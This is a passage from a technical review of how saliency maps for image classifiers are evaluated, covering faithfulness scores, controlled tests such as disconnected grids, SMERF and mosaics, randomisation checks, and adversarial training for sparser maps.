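This probably happens because scattered removals damage the whole picture, as they did in the masking experiments by Carter and colleagues. Stassin and colleagues warn that sparse gradient maps, which have many isolated pixels, usually beat other maps on deletion-type tests. Adding scattered, unused pixels to a map could therefore improve its deletion score, if removing them disrupts the network enough.

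The random maps had SaCo scores near zero on all three collections, partly by design, because each random group is about equally likely to have the larger effect. More worryingly, layer-wise relevance propagation scored only 0.01 on ImageNet with ten groups. Either that method is almost useless for these transformers or SaCo doesn't capture something the method gets right, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

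The order of removal changed the results here too. Integrated Gradients did best on the three scores that remove the highest-ranked pixels first and worst on the one that removes the lowest-ranked first. (Wu and colleagues call that last score comprehensiveness, while *What Makes a Good Explanation?* uses the same name for removing the highest-ranked pixels, so readers need to check which one a paper means.)

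Stassin and colleagues made the broadest comparison, applying 14 scores to nine saliency methods and three dummy maps: random values, an edge filter and a fixed blob in the centre of the image. They tested two networks on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and one on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. No faithfulness score ranked all three dummies near the bottom every time. Two deletion-type scores ranked the random map highly on ResNet-50, and another score ranked the central blob best on one dataset and worst on the other.

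The random map is the fairest of these dummy maps. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, and networks use edges, so the other two may by luck mark many pixels the network uses. A score that ranks them above a poor saliency method could therefore be correct.

Stassin and colleagues also recomputed the faithfulness scores with black, white and two kinds of random replacement. For some scores, including ordinary deletion, the rank correlation between two of these baselines was sometimes below 0.2, so the two rankings agreed on fewer than 60 per cent of the pairs of methods. Removing whole patches gave much more stable rankings, with correlations above 0.85. But that stability doesn't help much in detecting added pixels, since a patch can contain both used and unused pixels.

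### Scores aimed at unused pixels

A few scores directly penalize added pixels. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* describes non-sensitivity, which counts the pixels that get a score of zero although the model depends on them, plus the pixels that get a nonzero score although it doesn't. In the five-pixel model, the map (2, 0, 1, 0, 0) scores 1 because it gives zero to pixel 4, which the model depends on. The map (0, 2, 0, 0, 1) scores 5 because it is wrong about every pixel.

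But (5, 2, 4, 1, 0) also scores 1, this time because of the false score on pixel 2. The total therefore doesn't distinguish an omission from an addition. On a deep network, where nearly every pixel has some effect, the total would mostly reflect the number of zeros in the map, so a sparser map would nearly always look worse.

The dummy-feature test in *Explaining What Machines See* is more useful. It masks random patches, finds those that barely change the output, and checks whether the map scores them close to zero. If each patch is one pixel of the five-pixel model, the test finds pixels 2 and 5. Their average score is 0 in (2, 0, 1, 0, 0), 1 in (5, 2, 4, 1, 0) and 1.5 in (0, 2, 0, 0, 1), so the test penalises added pixels but not omitted ones.

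Masking one patch at a time fails when the model has more evidence than it needs. In the three-pixel model $f = \max(a, \min(b, c))$, masking any single pixel leaves the output at 1, so all three look like dummies and any map that marks them looks false. Masking combinations of patches would help, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. The result also depends on the baseline and on how small a change must be to count as zero.

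### What a joint report would need

Since no single score separates the two kinds of error, a report on a sparser map should give its size, its added share, its omitted share and the output it preserves. It should do so at several cut-offs. For example, smoothing the scores of the five-pixel model with the method of Tadesse and colleagues gave a map of about (3.1, 2.1, 2.3, 1.5, 1.0). We know that the model uses pixels 1, 3 and 4, so these can serve as the reference set:

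| Pixels marked | Set | Added share | Omitted share | Output kept, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1} | 0 | 2/3 | 5 |
| 2 | {1, 3} | 0 | 1/3 | 9 |
| 3 | {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 | 1/3 | 9 |
| 4 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | 1/4 | 0 | 10 |

A report on only the top two pixels would have missed the false one. Going from two pixels to three enlarges the map without preserving any more of the output. Researchers can look for this warning sign even when they don't know which pixels the model uses. It isn't proof that the added pixel is false, because a second dog in a photograph may also preserve no more of the output once the first is visible.

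For an ordinary network, the added share is only as reliable as the reference set, so the report has to state where that set came from. The reference should preferably be several sufficient sets instead of a single earlier map. The preserved output should be measured with at least two baselines, since Stassin and colleagues found that changing the baseline can change how the methods rank. It also helps to show how the results vary between images and to give the same figures for a random map of equal size. If the random map preserves nearly as much of the output, the score isn't evidence that the marked pixels matter.

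## Tests in which the important pixels are known

Some researchers avoid relying on an uncertain reference set by building tests in which they know at least partly which pixels matter, because they control the network's connections, the rule it learns or the picture it sees. Most of the experiments below date from 2021 to 2024, and nearly all used convolutional networks.

### A network that cannot see part of the picture

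In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele arranged four ImageNet photographs in a two-by-two grid. A convolutional network normally processes the whole grid, so each photograph can affect every class score. They instead ran each photograph through the network's convolutional layers separately and gave each one its own classifier. The class score for the top-left photograph then depends only on that photograph, so any importance that a saliency map for that score assigns to another cell is wrong. They call this set-up DiFull because it fully disconnects the cells.

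Their measure is the share of the map's positive score that falls in the right cell:

$$L = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{target cell}} A^+(p)}{\sum_{p \in \text{grid}} A^+(p)},$$

where $A^+(p)$ is the positive score of pixel $p$. A perfect map gets 1, and a map that spreads its score evenly gets 1/4. The quantity $1 - L$ is a version of the added share in which each pixel counts in proportion to its score, except that it misses any false marks inside the target cell.

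The tests used 2,000 maps per method on the networks VGG11 and ResNet18, and only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99 per cent confidence. The top-left and bottom-right photographs showed the same class. This repetition reveals methods that highlight anything resembling the class, whether or not the classifier receives it as input.

The raw gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation were nearly perfect. The test is easy for them because changing a disconnected pixel can't change the output, so its gradient is zero. Occlusion, which covers one small patch at a time and records how the output changes, did well for the same reason. But Grad-CAM and most of its variants marked both photographs of the repeated class.

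Grad-CAM can highlight objects that a classifier does not use because it averages the gradients across cells. Suppose a feature map that detects dogs has the value 1 in the two cells with dogs and 0 in the other two. The top-left classifier uses only the top-left cell, so the gradient is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 1/4 and multiplies the whole feature map by that number, which gives both dogs a score of 1/4. Half of the total score therefore goes to a dog in a cell that the classifier does not use. Layer-CAM, a variant that skips the averaging, did not have this problem.

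I don't think this failure counts against Grad-CAM on an ordinary ResNet18. That network averages each of its last feature maps over the whole image before it classifies, so every cell in a map has the same gradient, and Grad-CAM loses no information by averaging the gradients. The fault appears when the classifier treats parts of the image differently, as the disconnected one does.

Rao and colleagues also ran an older test on a grid with all its connections intact. The positive scores of the gradient methods, computed at the pixels, were nearly as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it. Heavy blurring adds pixels, yet it improved the Integrated Gradients map so much that the map beat Grad-CAM on VGG11. On the disconnected grid, the same blurring made the map slightly worse, because it spread some of the score across the borders between cells. The test on the connected grid may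 also count some correct marks as errors, since a network looking for one breed of dog can use features of another dog in the next cell.

The disconnected grid in effect tests only the dummy axiom. It can't show whether the marks inside the target cell are correct, so a gradient map full of speckle passes as long as the speckle stays in that cell.

### How random masks credit the wrong pixels

RISE also did poorly on the disconnected grid. It weights each random mask by the network's response, so an unused pixel gets credit whenever it is visible together with a used one. Sakowicz (2021) calls this saliency misattribution in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*.

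In the five-pixel model, $f = 5x_1 + 4x_3 + x_4$, an unused pixel can score highest when there are few masks. Suppose one mask shows pixels 1 and 2, for an output of 5, and another shows pixels 2 and 3, for an output of 4. Pixel 1 then scores 5 and pixel 3 scores 4, but pixel 2 scores 9 because both masks show it, even though the output does not depend on it.

More masks correct the order. Sakowicz writes that the effect diminishes as the number of masks approaches infinity, but this is only true of the errors that arise by chance. If each pixel is visible half of the time, the average output over all the masks that show a given pixel is

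$$(7.5,\; 5,\; 7,\; 5.5,\; 5).$$

A third of the total still goes to pixels 2 and 5, however many masks we use. Subtracting the average output over all masks, which is 5, corrects this and leaves (2.5, 0, 2, 0.5, 0), exactly half of each pixel's true contribution. In practice RISE builds its masks from coarse, blurred cells, so even after this correction an unused pixel can get some of its neighbours' credit.

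Sakowicz demonstrated the effect on a picture with a dog in the top cell, a cat in the bottom-right cell and nothing relevant in the bottom-left cell. As the chance of each cell being visible rose to 90 per cent, the irrelevant cell's score for "dog" approached that of the dog's cell. The cat's cell was less affected, because the network's probabilities must add up to 1 and a visible cat lowers the probability of "dog". False marks are therefore most likely to appear on plain background.

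Random masks can also omit pixels. In a photograph of several goldfish, Sakowicz placed the border between two mask cells across the highest-scoring fish. The masks then rarely left the whole fish visible, so its score dropped and a different fish became the most important in the map.

Rao and colleagues used 1,000 masks per map, so chance may explain part of RISE's poor result. But the constant credit alone would put a positive score in all four cells of the grid.

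### Models trained to follow a known rule

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, tested how saliency maps mark individual objects. Their framework, SMERF, uses black 64 by 64 pixel images with up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. Any of these can be absent, which gives 12 types of image. They label the images by a rule, train a convolutional network on them, and check that the network has learned the rule by testing it on new images of every type.

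The tests used seven rules. Under one of the two simple rules, the class depends only on the large box, and under the other, only on the letter. A harder rule requires both boxes. The other four are conditional. For example, under one of them the class depends on the large box if the small box is present, and on the letter if it isn't.

The test measures how much of each map's total score falls on the objects that matter and how much falls on the objects that don't. A method succeeds if more than half of the score is on the objects that matter, and it fails if the objects that don't matter get more of the score than those that do.

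Most of the ten methods succeeded on average on the simple rules, including Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation. The exceptions were the raw gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and the related method DeConvNet. One version of DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline image, was the only method that succeeded on every type of image under both rules. Adding irrelevant objects to the image moved some of the score onto those objects, even though the rule stayed the same.

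The black background probably helped some of the successful methods. If black is stored as 0, methods that multiply by the pixel values, such as Integrated Gradients, can't give the background any score. The raw gradient and SmoothGrad can, which lowers the share of their score that falls on the objects. Part of their poor result may come from speckle on the background rather than marks on the wrong objects.

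All the methods did worse on the harder rules. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation only just reached an average share of one half, and Grad-CAM fell further. Only one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation succeeded on every type of image under any of these rules, and it did so only under the rule that requires both boxes. Integrated Gradients highlighted essentially every object in every example shown, so a reader couldn't have worked out which rule the network was following.

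However, some of the marks that SMERF counts as errors are defensible. For example, when an image contains both boxes and the letter B, the network following the conditional rule above predicts class 1 because both boxes are present, and SMERF counts the letter as an object to avoid. But the large box and the letter together also guarantee class 1, because the large box determines the class if the small box is present, and the letter determines it if the small box is absent. In Huang and colleagues' terms, the letter is therefore relevant, and marking it is not a false addition. By my count, the same problem affects three of the six types of image in which this rule has an object to avoid.

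The problem doesn't arise under the rule that requires both boxes, because the letter never matters there. Even under that rule, only one method succeeded on every type of image, so the failures are real. But SMERF probably overcounts them under the conditional rules.

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar also replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. With this change, each method in its worst case placed far less than half of the score on the right objects, even under the simple rules.

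### Mosaics of ordinary photographs

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, kept the ordinary pretrained network and controlled only the picture. Each mosaic has four photographs, two of the class being explained and two of other classes. They assume that evidence for a class lies in the photographs of that class. A positive score there is a true positive (TP), and a positive score on another photograph is a false positive (FP). A negative score on another photograph is a true negative (TN), since it counts that photograph as evidence against the class. This gives measures familiar from the evaluation of classifiers, such as

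$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN + FP}.$$

Here TP, FP and TN are the total sizes of the scores, not numbers of pixels. Precision is therefore one minus the added share, weighted by score size. A map that puts 9 points on the right photographs, 1 on the wrong ones and gives no negative scores has a precision of 0.9 but a specificity of 0. B-cos, a type of network that produces its own saliency maps, had high precision but a specificity close to 0 because it gives hardly any negative scores. So low specificity may only mean that a map doesn't show evidence against the class.

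The largest test by Fresz and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet mosaics. The best average specificity on ResNet50 was below 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for random scores. Integrated Gradients was close to random on most measures, though its precision was better than random on mosaics that combined tabby cats with sports cars. Fresz and colleagues recommend layer-wise relevance propagation and SHAP for ImageNet, but add that both have clear weaknesses.

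These rankings are more consistent from image to image than those from the deletion-type scores. On ResNet50, Krippendorff's alpha for precision was 0.71 on ImageNet, while Tomsett and colleagues got at most 0.48 for the deletion-type scores. On VGG11, alpha for precision stayed below 0.6.

With an ordinary network, the important pixels are only approximately known. When the mosaics combined two similar breeds, the Bernese and the Greater Swiss mountain dog, precision dropped sharply. The maps may have been wrong, or the network may have based its prediction on the wrong dog.

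Fresz and colleagues also admit that a map marking a single pixel in the right place would get a perfect score. The measures of Rao and colleagues and of SMERF have the same weakness. All of them detect added pixels but barely penalise missing ones, so they favour extremely sparse maps.

### Maps that are sparse because they hide something

A map can also be sparse because the method cannot mark certain pixels. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021), in *GANMEX*, suspected that maps made with a black baseline are sparse for this reason. They wanted to explain why a network chose one class over another, such as why it classified a handwritten digit as a 0 and not a 6. Part of the explanation is that the 0 has black background where a 6 would have a stroke.

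With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, as in the X-ray example, because it multiplies the average slope by the pixel's difference from the baseline. Suppose the evidence for "0 and not 6" is $f = x_1 - x_2$, where pixel 1 lies on a stroke that only a 0 has and pixel 2 lies on a stroke that only a 6 has. The image of a 0 then has $(x_1, x_2) = (1, 0)$.

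| Baseline | Score of pixel 1 | Score of pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Black, (0, 0) | (1 − 0) × 1 = 1 | (0 − 0) × (−1) = 0 |
| A typical 6, (0, 1) | (1 − 0) × 1 = 1 | (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1 |

The black baseline gives the sparser map only because it leaves out half of the explanation. The map has no added pixels, and it satisfies the summation rule in both cases.

GANMEX chooses the baseline by training an image generator to turn the input into a similar, realistic image that the classifier assigns to the other class. Shih and colleagues compared the maps on three collections of images. They checked whether the highest-scoring pixels mattered by inverting up to 100 of them (so that black became white) and measuring how much the gap between the two classes' scores fell on average.

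| Images | Gini index, black baseline | Gini index, GANMEX | Fall, black baseline | Fall, GANMEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.909 | 0.919 | 0.614 | 1.421 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.606 | 0.783 | 0.346 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.565 | 0.626 | 0.298 | 0.494 |

On MNIST the two kinds of map were almost equally sparse, but inverting the pixels chosen with GANMEX had more than twice the effect. This fits what Shih and colleagues suspected but doesn't prove it. The comparison favours GANMEX somewhat, because inverting black pixels can draw the missing stroke of the other digit.

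Another test used images of a pizza or a stop sign pasted onto a bedroom or a bamboo forest, with each of the four combinations as a separate class. The network has to use the scene to tell a pizza in a bedroom from a pizza in a forest. But Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gave the shared object 2.44 times as much score per pixel as the scene. With a GANMEX baseline the ratio was 1.03, so even the better map didn't favour the scene. When the scene was the same and the objects differed, both baselines correctly favoured the object.

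### Masks that create evidence

Wagner and colleagues showed that an unrestricted mask search could make a network see a class that wasn't in the photograph. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues, in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, turned this danger into a score. They distinguish two properties:

- Completeness: if the network gives a label a high probability, the mask for that label should preserve it.
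- Soundness: if the network gives a label a low probability, the mask for that label should not raise it.

This completeness has nothing to do with the completeness of Integrated Gradients, the rule that the scores add up to the change in output.

To make the properties precise, let $f$ be the probability of a label on the full image. Let $g$ be its average probability in the insertion test, starting from a grey image. Leaving aside adjustments for very small probabilities,

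$$\text{completeness} = \min\!\left(\frac{g}{f},\,1\right), \qquad \text{soundness} = \min\!\left(\frac{f}{g},\,1\right).$$

On one CIFAR-10 photograph, the network gave "bird" a probability of at least 0.99 and "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001. With a mask for "bird", the average probability of "bird" was 0.90, so the mask was nearly complete. But a mask for "frog" on the same photograph raised the average probability of "frog" to 0.71. On a photograph of a ship, a mask for "cat" raised the probability of "cat" to 0.18. All the visible pixels came from the original photographs. The false evidence came from the choice of pixels to hide, because the positions of the grey pixels can carry a signal.

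The frog mask weakens the argument that if a set of pixels preserves a prediction, those pixels must have caused it. If a mask can make the model predict "frog" from an image of a bird, a similar mask for "bird" may work partly in the same way.

Even a simple linear model has this problem. The earlier model $f = 5x_1 - 3x_2$ outputs 2. If a positive output means class A and a negative one class B, the model predicts A, but keeping only pixel 2 gives −3, which appears to prove B. Gupta and colleagues show that allowing only a long enough run of neighbouring pixels can prevent this. If the pixels are in random order, such a run very probably has roughly the same balance of positive and negative contributions as the whole image, so it supports the same class.

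To fix this for photographs, they fill the hidden area with a random training image instead of grey, penalise rough masks, and find the mask on a coarse grid before enlarging it. The random filling makes the search harder because the marked pixels must outweigh another picture in the classifier's output. The table shows the result for each image's worst label, averaged over 1,000 images from Imagenette. Higher values are better.

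| Method | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Without the coarse grid | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| With a weaker penalty on roughness | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| With grey filling | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Dabkowski and Gal | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Random map | 0.38 | 0.69 |

The coarse grid and the penalty make the masks much sounder with little loss of completeness. This is a better argument for smooth masks than their pleasant appearance. But soundness alone is easy to achieve. The random map is sounder than several carefully optimised masks because it is not optimised to support a wrong label. A method can also compute one mask for the predicted label and return it for all the others. Gupta and colleagues call this cheating, and found that it raised the soundness of their own method without lowering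 its completeness.

A sound mask can still contain added pixels. In the five-pixel model, adding pixel 2 to {1} doesn't change the output, so pixel 2 can't support a wrong label and soundness doesn't fall. Enlarging and smoothing a mask improve soundness but can add such pixels. Soundness tests for invented evidence, so the containment rule is still needed to detect added pixels that the model doesn't use.

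### Maps of a network with random weights

If a map describes a model, it should change when the model does. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this that Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018. The test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, and compares the new map with the original after each step. A faster fall in similarity counts as a better result.

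An edge detector most clearly fails the test of replacing a network's learned weights with random ones, because its map stays just as sharp. A saliency map that mostly traces edges can likewise look convincing without reflecting what the network learned. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar report that only a few methods, namely the raw gradient and Grad-CAM, passed this test in 2018.

Shih and colleagues repeated the test on handwritten digits. With a black baseline, the maps from Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Occlusion still showed the shape of the digit after the whole network was randomised. Because of the black-pixel problem, the background scores zero whatever the weights are, so the outline of the digit remains. The maps with GANMEX baselines did change. But when Shih and colleagues trained the image generator without the classifier, randomising the network changed neither the baselines nor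 the maps, so GANMEX seems to pass mainly because its baseline depends on the network.

Hedström and colleagues review three faults in the 2018 test. Rescaling the maps or dropping the signs of their scores can change the result. Randomising the last layers first leaves the early layers intact, so even a faithful map may keep much of its structure. The usual similarity measures favour noisy maps, because two noisy maps look different even if nothing meaningful has changed.

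Averaging each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before the comparison, to reduce the effect of noise, made the gradient methods do worse. This suggests that noise had improved their earlier results. But the largest gap in similarity between methods on ResNet18 shrank only from about 0.50 to 0.46, so noise accounts for little of the difference.

Their other revision drops the comparison between maps and measures how much more complex the map becomes after full randomisation:

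$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map of the randomised network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores. A positive value is good, because a network that has learned nothing should give a less orderly map. A crisp edge map that doesn't change when the network is randomised gets 0. In tests of ten methods on four combinations of network and image collection, no method was consistently best, and none of the maps became as disordered as random scores.

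This version favours sparse maps, regardless of which pixels they mark. If we give each distinct value its own bin, the map (5, 0, 4, 1, 0) has an entropy of 1.33 and the map (5, 0, 0, 0, 0) has one of 0.50. If randomising the network produces five different scores, the entropy rises to 1.61 in both cases, an increase of 21 per cent for the first map and 222 per cent for the second. The map (0, 5, 0, 0, 0) would also get 222 per cent, although it marks only an unused pixel. The result can also be 0 when every pixel's score changes. If the randomised network gave (0, 5, 0, 4, 1) instead of (5, 0, 4, 1, 0), the histogram would stay the same.

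### Which failures carry over to ordinary models

The table lists the results for the most common methods. A dash means the test did not include the method or gave no clear result for it.

| Method | Disconnected grid | SMERF, simple rules | SMERF, harder rules | Mosaics | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | passes | fails | fails | – | passed in 2018, worse after denoising |
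| SmoothGrad | – | fails | fails | – | worse after denoising |
| Guided Backpropagation | passes | fails | fails | – | – |
| Integrated Gradients | passes | passes on average | borderline | close to random | fails on digits with a black baseline |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | – | passes on average | borderline | one of the best two | – |
| Grad-CAM | fails | passes on average | fails | – | passed in 2018 |
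| Occlusion | passes | – | – | – | fails on digits with a black baseline |
| RISE | fails | – | – | – | – |

No method passes every test, and passing one is little evidence that a method will pass another. Some failures are certain to occur in ordinary models too, because they follow from the method's formula. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline can't mark a black pixel as important in any network, and RISE always assigns importance to unused pixels that are visible alongside used ones. Grad-CAM's failure on the disconnected grid, by contrast, depends on an unusual classifier.

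The SMERF results are harder to transfer. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar regard them as a rough, optimistic upper bound on how well a method will do in practice, and the drop with natural backgrounds supports this. But the bound isn't guaranteed to hold, because a network that recognises a dog by its whole head may be easier to explain than one that checks for two boxes of only 4 by 4 pixels.

There is also a trade-off between certainty and realism. With the disconnected grid, we can be certain which marks are errors, but the network is one that nobody would use in practice. The mosaics use an ordinary network, but we can't tell whether a mark on the wrong dog is an error.

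The disconnected grid is still the most useful of these tests for evaluating a sparser map. It works for any classifier, including a vision transformer, because it only requires running each photograph separately. At a stated cut-off, the share of marked pixels outside the target cell is a lower bound on the added share for that grid. If this share is higher for the sparser map than for the map it replaces, the new method has a fault that no sparsity score would reveal.

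## Whether changing the model gives maps that are both sparse and faithful

We can train a network whose map is already sparse under a simple method such as the raw gradient, instead of looking for a better map of an existing network. If the new network uses fewer pixels, its map can be sparse without leaving anything out. The networks with smoothed ReLUs are an example of this approach, although their maps became less grainy rather than sparser.

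### Comparing maps and comparing models

Averaging each score in the five-pixel model's map with its neighbours left only pixel 2 marked, although the model doesn't use it. Suppose we instead change the model so that it averages each pixel with its neighbours before applying the same weights, (5, 0, 4, 1, 0). Pixel 2 then contributes a third of its value to the term for pixel 1 and a third to the term for pixel 3, so its weight is (5 + 4)/3 = 3. The new model's gradient is (1.67, 3, 1.67, 1.67, 0.33), which is the same map as before, but it now correctly shows how much weight the model gives each pixel.

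The added share is 1 in both cases when measured against the old reference set {1, 3}. A newly marked pixel may be an error if both maps come from the same model, but if the maps come from different models, it may show that the second model uses different evidence. The reference set therefore has to be the pixels that the second model uses. A map can also pass the containment test against the old reference set and still be wrong, for example if a retrained model used only pixel 2 and its map marked only pixel 1.

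We can often tell the cases apart by changing the newly marked pixel and running both networks. If only the new network's output changes, the new network uses evidence that the old one doesn't. If both outputs change, the old map wrongly left the pixel out. If the new network's output stays the same, the mark is probably false, unless the image contains enough other evidence to make up for the change.

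The five studies below all compare the maps of different networks, and none counts newly marked pixels. Three of the five share authors, so they are not fully independent.

### Why adversarial training makes maps sparser

Adversarial training is meant to make a network withstand small malicious changes to its inputs. Before each training step, a search changes each pixel of the training images by at most a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ to raise the network's loss as much as possible. The network then learns from the altered images.

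Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, explain the effect on maps for a network with one layer. Let the weights be $w$, and let the label $y$ be 1 or −1. The network is right when $y\langle w, x\rangle$ is positive, where $\langle w, x\rangle$ is the weighted sum of the pixels, and its loss is $g(-y\langle w, x\rangle)$ for some increasing convex function $g$. The worst change moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight. Pixel $i$ then lowers $y\langle w, x\rangle$ by $\varepsilon|w_i|$, so the loss becomes

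$$g\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y\langle w, x\rangle\big),$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Every weight now has a cost proportional to its size, and it is worth having only if the pixel predicts the label well enough to cover that cost.

To make this precise, they define the strength of a pixel as $a_i = \mathbb{E}[y x_i]$, the average product of label and pixel value, after shifting the values so that the averages for the two classes lie equally far from zero. Suppose the pixel is independent of the others within each class and has a non-zero weight. In one training step, the expected growth of the weight's absolute value is then at most

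$$\bar g'\,\big(\operatorname{sgn}(w_i)\,a_i - \varepsilon\big),$$

where $\bar g'$ is the average slope of the loss, which is never negative, and the learning rate is 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a positive weight, a pixel of strength 0.02 gets a limit of $-0.08\,\bar g'$, so its weight shrinks. A pixel of strength 0.5 gets a limit of $0.4\,\bar g'$, so its weight can keep growing. Without the adversary, both limits would be positive.

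Small weights lead directly to small scores. For a one-layer network $F$ and a baseline $x'$, Integrated Gradients gives

$$\text{score}_i = \big[F(x) - F(x')\big]\,\frac{w_i\,(x_i - x'_i)}{\langle w,\, x - x'\rangle}.$$

A pixel with a weight of zero therefore scores zero. This is the best case for the proposal, because the map becomes sparser by dropping only pixels that the new network ignores.

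Even for one layer, the argument describes only the average effect of a single training step, not the final trained network. The argument is also limited because neighbouring pixels in photographs are far from independent. Chalasani and colleagues can treat a group of related pixels together, but then they can only conclude that the group's weights shrink on average.

For deep networks, they ran experiments comparing adversarial training with a more familiar way of getting small weights, an ℓ1 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute weights to the loss. The table shows how much the Gini index of Integrated Gradients rose and how much accuracy fell, relative to ordinary training.

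| Data | Network | Gini gain, adversarial | Accuracy lost, % | Gini gain, ℓ1 penalty | Accuracy lost, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | deep | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | deep | 0.06 | 4.7 | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | deep | 0.081 | 0.57 | 0.022 | 1.51 |
| Mushroom (table of features) | one layer | 0.06 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
| Spambase (table of features) | one layer | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

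The penalty did almost as well as adversarial training on the one-layer networks, as the theory predicts, but much worse on the deep networks. Adversarial training therefore seems to make the maps of deep networks sparser by some means other than small weights, and the one-layer argument doesn't explain how. The comparison covers only sparsity and accuracy, so it can't show whether the sparser maps were faithful to the new networks.

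### Adding smoothing inside the network

Bhusal and colleagues also tested faithfulness and stability. For each of three image collections, they trained one convolutional network in the ordinary way, one adversarially, and one adversarially with an extra block near the input. The block blurs each feature map it receives with a 3 by 3 Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred maps using learned weights, and adds the result to the original maps. It is meant to reduce the sharp local changes that make gradients change abruptly.

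They measured the maps on 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly. The table gives the results for the raw gradient. Lower is better for instability, which is explained below, and higher is better for ROAD, which here measures the average drop in output.

| Images | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy, % | 89.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
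| | Gini index | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | Instability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| | ROAD | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, % | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| | Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| | ROAD | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette | Accuracy, % | 96.3 | 70.8 | 66.6 |
| | Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| | ROAD | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

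Adversarial training made the maps much sparser on the two collections of tiny images. On Imagenette, whose photographs are the most realistic, the Gini index rose by only 0.02 while accuracy fell by 25.5 points. The training on Imagenette may have gone badly, since the network was right only 12.2 per cent of the time under attack, hardly better than the 10 per cent it would get by always predicting the same class.

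The loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 also looks larger than it needs to be. Bhusal and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chalasani and colleagues set a limit of 1.0, presumably on a scale from 0 to 255, which would make it about 25 times smaller. The Gini index of Integrated Gradients rose by 0.10 with the larger limit and by 0.08 with the smaller one, but accuracy fell by 10.4 points with the larger limit and by about half a point with the smaller one.

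Instability is the largest change in the map, relative to the change in the network's class scores, among slightly altered images that keep the same prediction. If $\phi$ is the map and $z$ the vector of class scores, it is

$$\max_{x'}\ \frac{\big\|\big(\phi(x) - \phi(x')\big)/\phi(x)\big\|}{\max\big(\|z(x) - z(x')\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)},$$

where the division by $\phi(x)$ is pixel by pixel and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes maps change even when the output barely does, and that smoothing restores their stability. The second claim is too strong for the raw gradient. Smoothing undid about two thirds of the increase on Fashion-MNIST and four fifths on Imagenette, but almost none on CIFAR-10.

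The increase in instability may partly come from the formula. A pixel whose score goes from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as one that goes from 5 to 10, and a sparse map has many tiny scores. A network trained to resist small changes should also have class scores that move less, which makes the formula's denominator smaller. Instability could therefore rise even if the same pixels stayed important. On a simpler test, which compares an image's map with that of a noisy copy, adversarial training made the maps more stable, and smoothing made them more stable still.

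The choice of filter also matters. With a median filter instead of a Gaussian one, the raw gradient on Imagenette reached a Gini index of 0.58 and an instability of 2.55, better than the ordinary network on both measures. But with Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST, the median filter raised instability from 9.19 to 11.94.

The ROAD results don't suggest that the sparser maps are less faithful, but they are weak evidence that the maps are better. For Integrated Gradients, smoothing lowered the score only slightly, from 0.31 to 0.28 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.40 to 0.38 on Imagenette. A network could also lose confidence faster because it handles missing pixels less well, rather than because its map is better. Testing a random map on each network would have helped to separate these two explanations.

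Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision also rated the gradient maps from 1 to 5. The average rating for whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for the ordinary network, 2.99 for the adversarial one and 3.33 with smoothing. The average ratings for whether the students trusted the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, respectively. Some students said that the adversarial maps missed structure around the object, while the smoothed ones matched the object better.

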